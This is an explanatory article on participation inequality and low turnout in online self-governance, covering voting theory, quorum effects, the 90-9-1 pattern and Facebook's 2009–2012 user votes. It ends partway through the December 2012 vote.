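# Participation inequality and low turnout in online self-governance, and what they mean for setting AI behavior norms

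## Why most people do not take part: the value of one vote, rational ignorance and participation thresholds

Some online services and communities let their members vote on the rules, but usually very few do. In December 2012, fewer than one in a thousand of Facebook's roughly one billion users voted on whether to keep their right to vote on the site's policies. Any body that governs itself online, from Wikipedia to organizations run by votes of cryptocurrency token holders, has the same problem. Since 2023 it has also concerned AI companies, some of which have begun asking the public about AI behavior norms, the rules and defaults that a company wants its model to follow.

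Participation inequality means that a few members produce most of a community's activity, while most members produce little or none. In a vote, this appears as low turnout. A tiny group may then decide for everyone, and because people choose whether to take part (self-selection), that group may want different things from the rest. Much of the explanation for why people stay away comes from a theory of national elections that economists and political scientists developed in the 1950s and 1960s.

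### Turnout and its denominators

Turnout is the number of people who take part divided by the number entitled to. The numerator is usually easy to count, but the denominator depends on whom one chooses to include. For a national election, it may be registered voters or all citizens of voting age. For an online service, it may be every account ever opened, the accounts active in the past month, or only members who meet a condition such as a minimum number of contributions. Where votes attach to tokens, turnout is usually a share of tokens, so a dozen large holders can produce a respectable turnout even if thousands of small holders don't vote.

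The choice of denominator can greatly change the turnout figure. Suppose 50,000 people vote on a service with 10 million accounts, of which 2 million were active in the past month, and the notice of the vote reached 200,000 people. Turnout is then 0.5% of accounts, 2.5% of active users and 25% of the people who received the notice. All three figures are correct, but none can be usefully compared with a figure from another service that uses a different denominator.

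Low turnout also differs from turnout collapse, which is a fall over successive votes. A community with 1% turnout every year has low turnout, while one that goes from 40% to 25% to 10% has a collapse, even though its lowest turnout is ten times the first community's. Steady low turnout suggests a lasting cause, such as small stakes. A fall suggests that something changed. The novelty may have worn off, the votes may have become too frequent, or members may have seen that earlier results had no effect. Growth alone can also lower turnout, since if membership doubles and none of the newcomers vote, turnout halves even if all the existing voters keep voting.

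### The calculus of voting

Anthony Downs, an American economist, set out the basic reasoning in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). A decade later the political scientists Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, gave it the form that textbooks still use:

R = pB − C + D

R is a person's net reward from voting, and the person votes if it is above zero. B, the benefit of winning, is how much better off the person would be if their preferred option won instead of the other. It is zero for someone who finds both options equally bad, however strong their feelings. B measures the difference as the person sees it, so it is small for anyone who has never thought about the issue. The term p is the probability that this one vote changes the result. C is the cost of voting, mainly time and trouble. D is whatever the person gets from voting regardless of who wins,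 above all the satisfaction of having done a duty.

The probability p multiplies the benefit B but not the cost C. A voter always bears the full cost but gets the benefit only in the rare case where their vote decides the outcome. On an online service, p also depends on the probability that the company will act on the result, which is mostly not a factor in national elections. If a vote is advisory and members think there is a one in four chance that the company will follow it, p is a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

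Riker and Ordeshook were responding to several earlier analyses that left out D and concluded that voting is irrational, because the time and effort it takes usually outweigh the return. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how small p is.

### The chance that one vote decides

A single vote changes the result only when the other voters split evenly or, if their number is odd, when one side leads by one vote. The calculation is about the same in both cases. The probability that one vote changes the result, p, is therefore roughly the probability of a tie, which varies enormously with what one assumes about the other voters.

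If each of N voters chooses by tossing a fair coin, the probability of an exact tie is close to √(2/(πN)), or about 1 in 1,250 for one million voters. John Banzhaf proposed a well-known index of voting power in 1965 that rests on this coin-toss assumption.

Now suppose that each of a million voters favors option A with a probability of exactly 52%, again independently of the others. The standard deviation of A's share is 0.05 percentage points, so a tie lies 40 standard deviations away and has a probability of about 1 in 10^351. The philosopher Jason Brennan used a formula of this kind, from Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, against one argument for a duty to vote. As he explained in *On the probability of being decisive* (2012), under this formula p falls slowly as the number of voters grows and very fast as the expected split moves away from even.

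Both calculations assume that each voter's leaning is known in advance, which it never is in a real vote. If f is the probability density of A's share, as forecast before the vote, the chance that the share lands exactly on one half is about f(½)/N. If the share could fall anywhere between 40% and 60% with equal probability, f(½) is 5 and p is 1 in 200,000. If a forecaster expects 52% with a standard error of three points, f(½) is about 10.6 and p is about 1 in 94,000. The 52–48 case above has the same center, but p was effectively zero there because the calculation did not allow for the forecast being a few points off.

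Election records support the 1/N rule. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, reasoned that if each vote were an independent coin toss, percentage margins would shrink with the square root of the number of voters (an exponent of −0.5), making large elections far closer than small ones. In US presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16, and results from US legislatures and European national elections also lay much nearer to 0 than to −0.5. The reason is that voters do not decide independently, since a recession or a scandal moves many of them at once. To test this explanation, Gelman and colleagues removed the national swings from presidential results by congressional district and grouped the districts at random into artificial states. The exponent was then −0.494, almost exactly the value expected from coin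 tosses.

Mulligan and Hunter (2003), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, searched US records for elections that were tied or won by one vote. One in every 89,000 votes in congressional elections went to a candidate who tied or won by one vote, as did one in 15,000 in elections to state legislatures, which are smaller. For the US presidency, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state forecasts from a week before the 2008 election to estimate a voter's chance of deciding it. The average was 1 in 60 million, rising to about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most. With N at about 130 million voters, the average is about twice 1/N.

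In *Casting the decisive vote*, the philosopher Toby Ord derives a lower bound for p that needs hardly any data. It assumes only that the forecast curve has a single peak. At least one side of the 50% mark then does not contain the peak, and on that side the probabilities rise or stay level towards the middle. That side holds at least the underdog's whole chance of winning, u, spread over N/2 possible vote counts. The middle count is at least as likely as any other on that side, so its probability is at least the average, u ÷ (N/2). This means p is at least 2u/N, which is 1/N for evenly matched sides, 1/(5N) if the underdog has a 10% chance and 1/(50N) if it has a 1% chance. Ord also notes that in 1985 control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, with about 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote in one province, which the known-split formula implies should not happen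 in the lifetime of the universe.

This floor does not hold when the result is a foregone conclusion, and on this point the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Andrew Gelman, discussing Ord's argument in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), pointed out that the chance of a tie in California's presidential vote is much smaller than one divided by the state's number of voters, because everybody knows which party will win there. Votes on an online service can easily be this predictable. When almost everyone who cares is on the same side, a member who agrees with them can be confident that their side will win without their vote.

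Suppose voting takes two minutes, which a user values at 50 cents. Even at the favorable figure of 1 in 200,000 for p, pB would exceed C only if the outcome were worth more than $100,000 to that user, and hardly anyone has that much at stake in a website's rules.

### Rational ignorance

Services often respond to low turnout by making it easier to vote, with a link in an email or a button on the screen. This doesn't help users learn enough to decide how to vote, which usually takes more effort than voting when the question is about rules. A user can click a button in ten seconds, but reading two versions of a privacy policy, or a long specification of how an AI model should handle conflicting instructions, may take hours. Working out what the difference would mean in practice takes even longer.

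Downs drew the consequence for elections in his 1957 book, and it is usually called rational ignorance. A person chooses not to learn about an issue because p is so small that the expected benefit of one vote doesn't justify the effort. An uninformed guess is as likely to push the result the wrong way as the right way, so its expected value is zero. If study raises the probability of picking the better side to q, the expected gain is pB(2q − 1). If the better rule is worth $100 to the user, q is 90%, and p is 1 in 200,000, the gain is $0.0004, or four hundredths of a cent. No plausible improvement in the readability of a policy document would make studying it worth the effort for a gain that small.

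A user who does not study the issues before a vote may still spend an evening comparing phones, because their choice of phone is certain to take effect. This kind of ignorance therefore has nothing to do with stupidity or laziness. People can also be rationally ignorant without calculating what their vote is worth, since they only need a rough sense that their effort will make no difference.

Rational ignorance predicts low turnout and also participant skew, a difference between those who take part and the whole population. Some uninformed members will notice that they have no basis for a choice and abstain, even if voting takes no effort. Those who do vote will tend to be already informed, because they work in the field, follow the subject for pleasure or have a grievance that made them read the rules. But people who enjoy taking sides may also vote, even if they know very little.

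### Collective action

Voting on proposals is only a small part of governing a community. Somebody also has to notice the problem, draft a rule, argue for it and rally support. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups do so little of this even when every member would gain.

A good rule benefits all members, including those who did not help create it. Each member weighs the effort of helping against their own share of the gain, which is tiny in a large group. Everyone does best by leaving the work to others, so it does not get done. Olson allowed for two main exceptions. In a small group, one member's share may be large enough to justify doing all the work alone. A group can also offer selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute, such as the insurance a trade union provides to its members.

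The argument also explains whose interests get attention. Suppose a rule on data sharing costs each of one million users $1 a year and brings ten advertisers $100,000 each, so that the total cost equals the total gain. An advertiser will hire a lawyer and submit comments on every draft, while a user will not spend five minutes on it. A vote is supposed to correct this by giving each person equal weight, but it leaves out users who don't take part.

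### Why so many people vote in national elections

Tens of millions of people vote in elections where p is one in many millions, though almost none of them would if they weighed only pB against C. Adding D to the formula removes this contradiction, but if D is whatever amount makes people vote, the theory fits any turnout and so cannot explain it. Riker and Ordeshook tried to answer this problem with survey evidence that citizens behave as if they made the calculation, voting more when they expected a close race and when they felt a stronger duty. The theory is bad at predicting how many people vote, but better at predicting what raises or lowers turnout.

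The best-known reply to the objection is that people vote out of a sense of duty, which they learn from others. Schools teach that voting is a duty, public figures repeat it, and friends ask on election day whether one has voted. Another reply is that people vote out of habit. Someone who has voted in every election since the age of 18 does not reconsider the decision each time, and fixed dates and familiar polling places help keep the routine going.

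The altruistic reply, which Gelman made with Aaron Edlin and Noah Kaplan, is that a rational voter need not be selfish. A voter who cares about other people counts the benefit to all of them. That benefit grows in proportion to N while p shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the two effects cancel. Suppose the better rule in the example above is worth 10 cents to each of one million users. The total benefit is $100,000, which multiplied by a 1 in 200,000 chance gives 50 cents, exactly the cost of voting. The result would be the same with a hundred million users. Ord states the general rule that voting is worth it roughly when the better option's value to the average member exceeds the cost to the voter. Gelman does not believe that most people vote because of such a calculation, only that it can justify voting in a close contest with high stakes.

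Online services lack most of what these replies rely on. Their users are customers, and people are not raised to think that customers have a duty to vote on terms of service. Members who have given years of unpaid work to a shared project may feel something like civic duty, but an ordinary account holder has no reason to. Votes come at irregular intervals, often years apart, so no habit forms. Users also usually have no political parties to help them. In a national election, voters can tell from a party label roughly what they would get, which spares them most of the work of learning about the options, and party workers then remind them to vote.

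Only the altruistic benefit could in principle survive online, since it does not shrink as the number of members grows. But it depends on conditions that a service may not meet. A voter must believe that the result will bind the company, that one option is clearly better for other people, and that the difference is worth more than a few cents to each of them. The second belief again requires learning, because an altruist who cannot tell which rule is better for others has no more reason to vote than an egoist.

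Online votes have a very low C, which helps, but even ten seconds of effort outweighs a benefit of almost nothing.

### Participation thresholds and the reward for staying home

Organizers who fear that a handful of people will decide for everyone often set a participation threshold, or quorum. A turnout threshold makes a vote void unless a given share of eligible voters take part. An approval threshold requires the votes in favor to reach a given share of all eligible voters, however many vote against. Other thresholds apply before any vote, such as the number of signatures a petition needs to go on the ballot or to get an official answer. In Italy, campaigners need 500,000 signatures to call a referendum on repealing a law, and the result counts only if a majority of eligible voters take part.

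A turnout threshold can reward abstention. Suppose 100 people are entitled to vote and at least 50 must do so for a change to pass. Thirty favor the change, 25 oppose it, and 45 do not care and will not vote. If all the supporters and opponents vote, turnout is 55 and the change passes by 30 to 25. If the opponents stay home, turnout is 30 and the change fails. Even six absent opponents are enough, since they bring turnout down to 49. Staying home works because the 45 indifferent people then count, in effect, against the change. If no opponents vote, supporters need 50 votes of their own, half of everyone entitled to vote, rather than just more votes than the opponents.

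The rule can even make a vote count against the person who casts it. If 30 supporters and 19 opponents vote, turnout is 49 and the change fails. If one more opponent votes, turnout reaches 50 and the change passes by 30 to 20. In the calculus, pB is negative for that voter.

With an approval threshold, by contrast, opponents gain nothing by staying away. If the change needs 25 votes in favor, the 30 supporters have enough, and the opponents cannot block it by abstaining. If it needs 35, the supporters fall short whether or not the opponents vote, so abstaining does the opponents no harm.

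Several studies have tested this reasoning. In *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010) modeled how people vote when they oppose a change and expect to be in the minority. They found that a turnout threshold, though meant to secure broad participation, gives these people a reason to abstain. They then examined all referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that were then European Union members. A turnout threshold was associated with an increase in abstention of more than ten percentage points. Countries with thresholds may also differ from the others in ways that affect turnout, so a laboratory test is useful. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015) ran one and found that both turnout and approval thresholds lowered participation and made complete boycotts by supporters of the status quo much more likely. The effect was significantly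 larger under a turnout threshold.

That last finding conflicts with a theoretical result in Herrera and Mattozzi's *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, which models parties that spend effort on getting their supporters to the polls and concludes that the two kinds of threshold always lead to the same outcomes. Perhaps people in a laboratory respond to the obvious chance to boycott under a turnout threshold, while fully calculating parties would recognize that the two thresholds are equivalent. The paper also concludes that turnout that falls short of a threshold might often have exceeded it if the threshold had not existed, so organizers should be careful in interpreting a failed vote.

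Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, found that a participation threshold can work against the status quo. If opponents stay home and supporters reach the required number anyway, the change passes with almost no votes against it. They also described a danger to the secret ballot. When one camp boycotts, anyone seen entering a polling station has in effect revealed a vote for the other camp, and neighbors or employers can apply pressure. Online, a public list of who has voted would have the same effect.

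### Italy's referendums of June 2025

Italy's vote on five proposals on June 8 and 9, 2025, is a recent example of strategic abstention. Four proposals would have strengthened worker protections, and the fifth would have cut from ten years to five the time that adults from outside the European Union must live in Italy before applying for citizenship. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's right-wing coalition opposed the proposals and, according to Gulf News' *Italian citizenship referendum and job protections fails because of low turnout*, openly supported abstention. Meloni went to a polling station in Rome but did not cast a ballot, Africanews' *Italy's referendum on citizenship and labour laws fails due to low turnout* (2025) reported.

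Turnout was 30.6% of eligible voters, far below the required majority, and all five proposals failed. That figure covers the 61,591 polling sections inside Italy (Italy News, *No quorum in referendum yet strong “Yes” vote*, 2025). Including Italians registered abroad, turnout was just under 30%. Those who voted overwhelmingly supported the labor proposals, with close to 90% in favor of repealing the dismissal rules, and about 65% supported the citizenship proposal. These percentages are a poor measure of what Italians as a whole wanted, because so many opponents deliberately stayed away.

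The result also doesn't show how much the boycott achieved. Some of the 70% followed their party's advice and others had no interest in labor law, but the count doesn't separate the two groups. Turnout was even lower, about 21%, for five referendums on the justice system in June 2022, so indifference alone can keep turnout very low. The effect of a boycott is clearer in Italy's closest case. In April 1999, a proposal to change the electoral law won more than 91% of the valid votes but failed because turnout was 49.6%, about 207,000 voters short of the threshold. Nearly two million people voted against it. If another 207,000 opponents had also voted against it, the proposal would have passed. Italian parties have learned from such results. Articolotre's *Referendum abrogativo* (2026), which describes the same threshold as still in force, calls abstention a deliberate political strategy.

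Opponents of a change on an online service rarely need a strategy. If a vote normally draws 1% of users and the threshold is 30%, every proposal fails because too few people vote. For supporters, p is now the chance that turnout will land exactly on the threshold. When they expect turnout to fall far short, that chance is practically zero, so they have no reason to vote either. The proposal then fails because people expected it to, and each void vote strengthens the expectation that the next will fail. Turnout can collapse this way even if members care as much as they ever did. Replacing the turnout threshold with an approval threshold would remove the reward for boycotting, but it would not help supporters who believe that the required number is out of reach.

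## The 90-9-1 pattern and what measurements of online activity show

The 90-9-1 pattern is a common summary of participation inequality in online communities: 90% of members only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% make most of the contributions. It describes how unevenly people contribute, and the measurements behind it vary far too much to forecast turnout or to treat 10% as the natural limit on turnout.

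### Where the rule comes from

The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen made the pattern famous. Nielsen (2006), in *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality in Social Media and Online Communities*, wrote that participation "more or less" follows it, and credited earlier work by Will Hill, who studied the inequality at Bell Communications Research in the early 1990s. In a later version of the rule, Nielsen (2024), in *UX Roundup*, wrote that the top 1% make about 90% of all contributions and the next 9% make about 10%.

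Some early data were much less extreme than the 90-9-1 pattern. In 1998 Hill and three colleagues published a study of more than two million messages on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web. The most active 3% of posters had written 25% of the messages, and 27% of the messages came from people who had posted only once. The study counted only people who had posted, so it could not show how many just read.

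*Jakob Nielsen on Participation Inequality on the Web* reproduces the 2006 article's figures for Wikipedia, which were more extreme. Wikipedia had 68,000 active contributors, equal to 0.2% of its 32 million US visitors, and its 1,000 most active people made about two-thirds of the edits. The 0.2% isn't a true share because the contributors came from all countries, while the visitor count covered only the US.

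### The curve behind the three groups

The three groups simplify a smooth curve. Suppose we rank members from most to least active. In a power-law distribution, the member at rank r makes a/r^b contributions, where a is the output of the most active member and b sets how fast output falls down the ranking. The physicist Michael Nielsen has applied this formula to online participation. When b is 1, the formula is Zipf's law, under which the second member makes half as many contributions as the first, and the hundredth makes a hundredth as many. Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very active members account for a large part of the total.

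If a community of 10,000 people follows Zipf's law and its most active member makes 1,000 contributions, all members together make about 9,788. The top 100 members make about 5,187 of these, or 53%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of b and for a larger community.

| Exponent b | Top 1% of 10,000 members | Top 10% of 10,000 members | Top 1% of a million members | Top 10% of a million members |
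|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 31% | 10% | 32% |
| 1 (Zipf's law) | 53% | 76% | 68% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

The curve does not determine how many people only read. In the example, everyone below rank 1,000 would make less than one contribution, so in practice about 90% of members would post nothing. If the count ran ten times as long and everyone kept the same pace, even the lowest-ranked member would have posted once. No one would then be a pure reader, yet the top 1% would still produce 53% of the content.

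### Tests in health forums

Two studies tested the rule in 2014. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014) analyzed 578,349 posts from four support forums with a total of 63,990 registered members. The forums covered problem drinking, depression, panic disorder and quitting smoking. The top 1% wrote 73.6% of the posts, the next 9% wrote 24.7%, and the remaining 90% wrote 1.7%.

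These results show that a few people wrote most of the posts. The study concluded that they also confirmed the rule, but van Mierlo chose the 1%, 9% and 90% cuts in advance, so the data could not have produced different groups. Some of the bottom 90% had also posted, since 19.4% of members had done so at least once. *Employing the Gini coefficient to measure participation inequality* covered the same forums to the end of 2015 and reported shares from 16% in the smoking forum to 37% in the panic forum. However, anyone could read the forums without registering, so the true share of people who only read was higher than these figures imply.

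Carron-Arthur, Cunningham and Griffiths (2014), in *Describing the distribution of engagement in an Internet support group*, asked whether a curve would describe participation better than three groups. They used data from BlueBoard, an Australian mental health forum with 7,434 members, where the top 1% had written 85.8% of the posts. A power law with an exponent of 1.427 explained 98.6% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Post counts did not jump between the supposed types of member. The last person in the top 1% had written 142 posts, and the next person had written 141.

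The fit is worse at the very top. The fitted formula predicts about 64,000 posts for the most active member, who actually wrote 11,994. On BlueBoard, the top 1%'s share of posts also depends heavily on whether members who never posted are counted. Only 2,932 members, or 39%, had ever posted. The top 1% of those was 29 people, and *What's all the talk about?*, a study of the forum's topics, reports that they wrote 74% of the posts.

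### Wikipedia and the choice of unit

Counting edits can exaggerate the role of heavy contributors, because correcting a comma and writing a whole article can each count as one edit. In 2006 the programmer Aaron Swartz looked at who had written the surviving text of several Wikipedia articles, and found that most of it came from people who had made few edits. A year later Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues at the University of Minnesota weighted each word by how often people had viewed it, and found that the most active 0.1% of editors still accounted for nearly half of what people read. Their evidence is stronger because Swartz examined only a few articles.

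Participation can also be measured in time. In *Using Edit Sessions to Measure Participation in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) noticed that editors work in bursts, and used the length of these bursts to estimate how many hours each person had spent editing.

### Recent measurements on large platforms

The best recent data come from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm shows a note to all users only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. X publishes the notes and ratings, so researchers can measure how much each volunteer contributes.

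Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, examined 1.8 million Community Notes written up to July 2025. The top 1% of authors wrote 28% of them and the top 10% wrote 58%. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone contributes equally to nearly 1 when one person writes everything, was 0.68. Authorship is even more concentrated among the notes that the algorithm rates helpful. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), whose data now run to June 2026, reports that the top 1% of authors have written 36% of the helpful notes since 2024.

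Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient for each month and found that it fell to about 0.5 from late 2023, which they took as a sign that the system was becoming more inclusive. The fall may be real, but the monthly figure is lower than 0.68 partly because 0.68 covers a longer period. The difference in total notes between someone who writes ten every month and someone who writes only once grows with each month counted.

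*Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) analyzes eight datasets from X, YouTube and Gab in five-day windows. Activity nearly always lay closer to a power law than to an exponential curve, in which extreme users would be much rarer, and inequality stayed largely stable over time. But the number of posts per user sometimes showed little skew. The short windows may also explain this exception, since five days may be too few for anyone to post far more than others.

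Participation inequality varies widely across comment sections. For *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) collected 260 million comments by 6.2 million users of Naver News, South Korea's largest news site. The top 10% of commenters wrote half of the comments, and the bottom half wrote 15%. Inequality was highest for political news and rose during presidential elections. *Temporal Dynamics of User Engagement in Professional Video Communities* found that 8% of commenters on legal videos on the Chinese platform Bilibili wrote 40% of the comments, which it classes as moderate.

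Jakob Nielsen now believes that the pattern has become much more extreme, but he gives weak evidence for this. In *Don't Design for Average Users*, he presents Wikipedia figures from 2006 as modern and writes that the top 1% of TikTok creators make 147 times as many videos as light posters. In his 2024 article, which used Pew Research Center data, that ratio compared the most active 25% of American adult users with the other 75%.

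### Fewer pure readers than the rule implies

In some communities, far fewer than 90% of members only read. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* found that 60% of the 774 members of a Facebook group for people coping with narcolepsy after a flu vaccination had posted or commented. Contribution was still very unequal, since ten people had started 42% of the discussions. So many members may have contributed because the group was small and they shared a serious problem.

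The share of readers falls further when researchers count people instead of accounts on one site. Research published by the BBC in 2012 found that 77% of British internet users took part online in some way, including through easy actions such as sharing a link or replying to a post. Most users of each individual site could still be readers. If everyone uses ten sites and contributes to only one, each site can have 90% readers even though everyone contributes somewhere.

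### Why a few people do so much

Differences in motivation and free time are the most obvious cause of unequal participation, and their effects multiply. A person with four times the interest, four times the free time and four times the writing speed of another may produce 64 times as much. *Demographic and Indication-Specific Characteristics Have Limited Association With Social Network Engagement*, a study of 24,954 members of four health forums, found that age, sex and similar traits do little to identify such people in advance.

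Free time can't be the whole explanation, because AI agents show a similar skew. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, 46% of 15,082 accounts had posted or commented exactly once and 6.7% had done so more than 20 times, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Motivation may still matter there, since some of the people who set up the agents may have quickly lost interest.

Another proposed cause is cumulative advantage, in which people who contribute gain skill, recognition and contacts that lead them to contribute more. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested one form of this on Community Notes. A note needs a helpfulness score of 0.4 before the public can see it, so authors whose first note scored just above 0.4 should closely resemble those whose first note fell just short. If success encouraged people, the first group should have been more likely to write again. The study found no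 clear effect across 134,525 first-time authors. Recognition may work differently where contributors can build a reputation. Carron-Arthur and colleagues point out that several processes can produce a Zipf distribution, so the cause can't be identified from the shape of the curve alone.

The effort an action takes has a clearer effect on how many people take part. In a typical month, about 40,000 people write Community Notes, while 605,000 write or rate them. But rating is no more equal than writing. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analyzed 184 million ratings and found that about 20% of raters gave about 80% of them (Gini coefficient 0.78). An easy action brings in more people, but it also lets the most motivated people repeat it thousands of times. *Patterns of eHealth Website User Engagement Based on Cross-site Clickstream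 Data* attributes heavy tails to this lack of a natural limit on repetition.

### What the pattern implies for votes

A ballot limits each member to one vote. On BlueBoard, 74 people wrote 86% of the posts. If all 2,932 members who had ever posted voted on a rule, and nobody else did, those 74 would cast only 2.5% of the votes. But turnout would be 39% of members, and the 4,502 who had never posted would have no say. If only the 74 voted, they would decide the result.

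Unequal contribution and low turnout are therefore separate problems. If every member of a forum posts but one writes half of the messages, participation is full but contribution is very unequal. If only 1% of members vote in a ballot, turnout is very low even though every voter has equal weight. Limiting each person to one vote gives voters equal weight but doesn't raise turnout. It also doesn't limit how much people contribute to the discussion before the vote, so heavy contributors can still write most of the proposals and arguments.

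Limiting each person to one vote does less to prevent concentrated influence when votes are frequent. Each Community Notes rater can rate a note only once, but there are more than two million notes, and the same people rate many of them. Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, and 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly visible notes (3%) lost that status. Removing as many ratings by other people might also have changed the status of some borderline notes. The paper suggests capping individual activity or giving hyperactive raters less weight. A community that votes every week could face the same concentration, even if each person gets only one vote per ballot.

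Heavy contributors can also differ from other users. Nudo and colleagues found that the most active tenth of raters were the most politically polarized, judging by which party's posts they tended to defend. On Naver News, frequent commenters were more likely to write hostile comments. A company that uses comments to judge what its users want will therefore hear most from people who may be unusual, and a vote corrects this only if the quieter users take part.

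The 90-9-1 pattern can't predict whether members will vote. The share of members who ever contributed ranged from 16% to 60% in the communities above, and it depends on the period, the denominator and what counts as a contribution. Voting is also a different act from posting, and members can do either without the other. Treating the 10% who contribute as likely voters would have predicted about 100 million votes in Facebook's ballot of December 2012, when fewer than one million people voted. The same method would underestimate turnout in national elections, where many people vote who never comment on politics in public. Turnout depends on the effort, stakes and sense of duty in the calculus of voting, which a count of posts does not measure.

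## Facebook's three user votes, 2009 to 2012

Facebook asked all its users to vote on its rules in April 2009, June 2012 and December 2012. Fewer than 0.4% of its active users took part each time. In the third vote, 88% of voters chose to keep the existing rules, which included the right to vote, but the company stopped holding votes afterward.

### The 2009 protest and the promise of votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service without announcing the change. According to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009), the website Consumerist warned that the company now had complete control over users' photos and other content, even after they deleted their accounts. Users formed protest groups, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy organization, threatened to complain to the Federal Trade Commission. Facebook quickly restored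 the old terms.

On February 26, 2009, Facebook published drafts of two new documents, a list of principles and a Statement of Rights and Responsibilities (Facebook, 2009). It promised that users could comment on the drafts for a month and then vote on them. Later policy changes would also go to a vote if enough users commented, but the company would still make decisions about products itself.

The draft rules set two thresholds, according to *Digital Life* in the Chicago Tribune (Wong, 2009). More than 7,000 users had to comment on a change to trigger a vote, and the result would bind Facebook only if more than 30% of active users voted. Facebook had 175 million active users, defined as people who had visited the site in the past 30 days, so a binding result needed more than 52.5 million voters. A spokesman told Wong that the company did not want a "vocal minority" to decide issues. Wong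 suspected the threshold was so high that Facebook would never have to carry out a change that users suggested.

### April 2009: new terms of service

The first vote asked users to choose between the existing terms and the two new documents, which stated that users own their information. It ran from April 16 to 23, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS*, though ABC News reported that it lasted four days. Facebook publicized the vote widely. Adweek's *Facebook Governance Results* lists messages in several languages at the top of everyone's profile, virtual gifts, and posts that told people when their friends had voted. MediaPost also reports ads displayed 60 million times and a video in which Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, explained the vote.

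By Facebook's count, cited in Robertson's *Mark Zuckerberg wants to democratize Facebook*, 665,654 people voted. About 74% of them chose the new documents. Facebook had roughly 200 million users, so turnout was 0.33%. The company had originally promised the vote to people who were active on February 25. If there were about 175 million of them, turnout was 0.38%.

The result was only advisory, but Facebook adopted it anyway. The company's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said Facebook would consider lowering the threshold for future votes (Ortutay, 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*), but it was still 30% at both later votes. Robertson points out that following the majority was easy because most voters had approved what the company already wanted to do.

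### June 2012: privacy and data use

The next vote came three years later. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, count twelve policy proposals between 2009 and 2012. The first went to a vote without needing 7,000 comments. Only two of the other eleven drew the 7,000 they needed, both in 2012.

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, started the campaign behind the June vote. He had complained about Facebook to the Irish data protection authority, which audited the company, and Facebook revised its policies in response. His group, Europe versus Facebook, then urged users to comment on the revisions. The data use policy drew 10,500 comments in English and 30,000 in German, according to EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012).

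Users could choose only between the existing documents and Facebook's new versions, and neither option included what the commenters had asked for. Schrems, quoted in The Register's *Activist claims victory in forcing Facebook vote over rule changes* (2012), suggested voting for the existing documents. One of the changes let Facebook keep some advertising data for longer than 180 days, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012).

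Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice president for communications, opened the vote on June 1 with a post titled *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, and voting closed on June 8. Accounts differ on how well Facebook publicized it. According to Computerwoche's *User vote on Facebook privacy policies hasn't stemmed criticism*, the company said it had displayed notices nearly a billion times. Schaeffer (2012), in *Your Voice–Your Vote?*, a post for the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that only the two million followers of Facebook's Site Governance page would receive a notification. Both figures could be right, because ads in news feeds are separate from notifications and the same person may see an ad many times.

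The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* gives a final count of 342,632 voters, of whom 297,883 (87%) wanted to keep the existing documents. Turnout was 0.038% of about 900 million users. Facebook put its new versions into effect within hours after voting closed.

### December 2012: the vote on voting

On November 21, 2012, Facebook proposed to end the votes. Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, argued that the 7,000-comment rule had encouraged users to write many comments instead of good ones. The company would keep a seven-day comment period and add webcasts and a way to send questions to its chief privacy officer. The proposal would also allow Facebook to share data with affiliates such as Instagram and loosen the limits on who could message a user. EPIC's *Privacy Groups Ask Facebook to Withdraw Proposed Changes* (2012) quotes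 a letter in which EPIC and the Center for Digital Democracy argued that the changes broke the company's earlier commitments to users. The Daily Dot reported that users posted more than 20,000 comments, which triggered a vote.

The vote ran from December 3 to 10. *Responding to Your Feedback* (Schrage, 2012) confirmed that the 30% rule still applied and said that the company had clarified its text on affiliates after reading the comments. The ballot asked which documents should govern the site, so users had to accept or reject all the changes together. *What Facebook users need to know about the big vote* (Guynn, 2012) explained that users could not vote from their own Facebook page and had to follow an emailed link or find a separate page. Facebook emailed more than one billion users this time, according to a spokesperson in Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About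 Governance Vote*.

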